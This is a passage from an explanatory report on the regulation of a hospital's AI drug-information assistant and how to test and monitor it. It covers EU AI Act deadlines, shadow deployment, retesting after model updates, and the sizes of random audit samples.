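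The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, delaying the main duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, including developers outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

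The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, where appropriate, how well it performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for. This requirement covers performance by group of people, not by subject. The Act also requires developers to design these systems so that human overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely on them too much.

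The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends measuring a system under conditions similar to those in which people will use it. For a hospital considering a drug-information assistant, that is a good argument for testing each subject that staff ask about, although the framework doesn't explicitly call for this.

### Monitoring after release

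A test measures one version of a system at one time. Medical Device Network reports the FDA's view that static benchmarks can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real-world conditions. Before release, a hospital can narrow the gap between benchmark and real-world performance through shadow deployment, in which the system answers real questions but staff can't see its answers. The hospital can then grade a sample of those answers without exposing any patient to an error.

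After release, the hospital should retest every subject whenever the model, the prompt or the search sources change. Running the same questions on the old and new versions makes small changes easier to detect, because the comparison depends only on questions whose results differ. Suppose that after an update, 20 of the 600 dose questions change from a safe result to a confident error and 8 change the other way. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Among thousands of questions from all subjects, those 12 extra errors could easily go unnoticed.

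The developer may change the model without telling anyone. The founder of Innolitics, a consultancy, has suggested to the FDA that device makers rerun a test every night to catch such changes, and the firm advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes. A company that makes a regulated device can also agree a plan for its future updates with the FDA in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device needs no new supplement if it follows such a plan and the device remains safe and effective.

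Users and their questions also change, so the hospital should count the questions in each subject every month, including those that fit no subject. If the number of dose questions doubles, reviewers will have twice as much work on that subject. A new drug can change what users ask within a subject without changing that subject's share of questions, so someone should also read a sample. The hospital can also easily track the share of questions the model declines in each subject. A sudden fall with no obvious cause is a good reason to retest.

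Specialists see only the questions that the system passes to them, which are those where the model's confidence is low, so their reviews miss its confident errors. To find those errors, the hospital has to grade a random sample of the answers nobody checked.

The sample must be fairly large. In the worked example, about 3% of the interaction answers that staff saw were wrong. Suppose that rate doubles to 6%.

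| Answers audited | Raise the alarm at | False alarm if the rate is still 3% | Chance of catching a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 errors | about 3% | about 39% |
| 300 | 15 errors | about 4% | about 79% |

An audit of 100 answers a month would probably miss the change in the first month, so the hospital should also total the results each quarter. The plan should state what happens when an alarm goes off. The safest rule is to put the subject under review at once and decide after a full retest whether to reopen it.

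The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release captures only one version of a model and can cost enough to bankrupt a company. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. For a hospital, the trade is reasonable where errors do little harm, as with the pharmacogenetics questions that passed on a small test. It is much harder to defend for pregnancy, because monitoring can find a confident error only after someone has received it.
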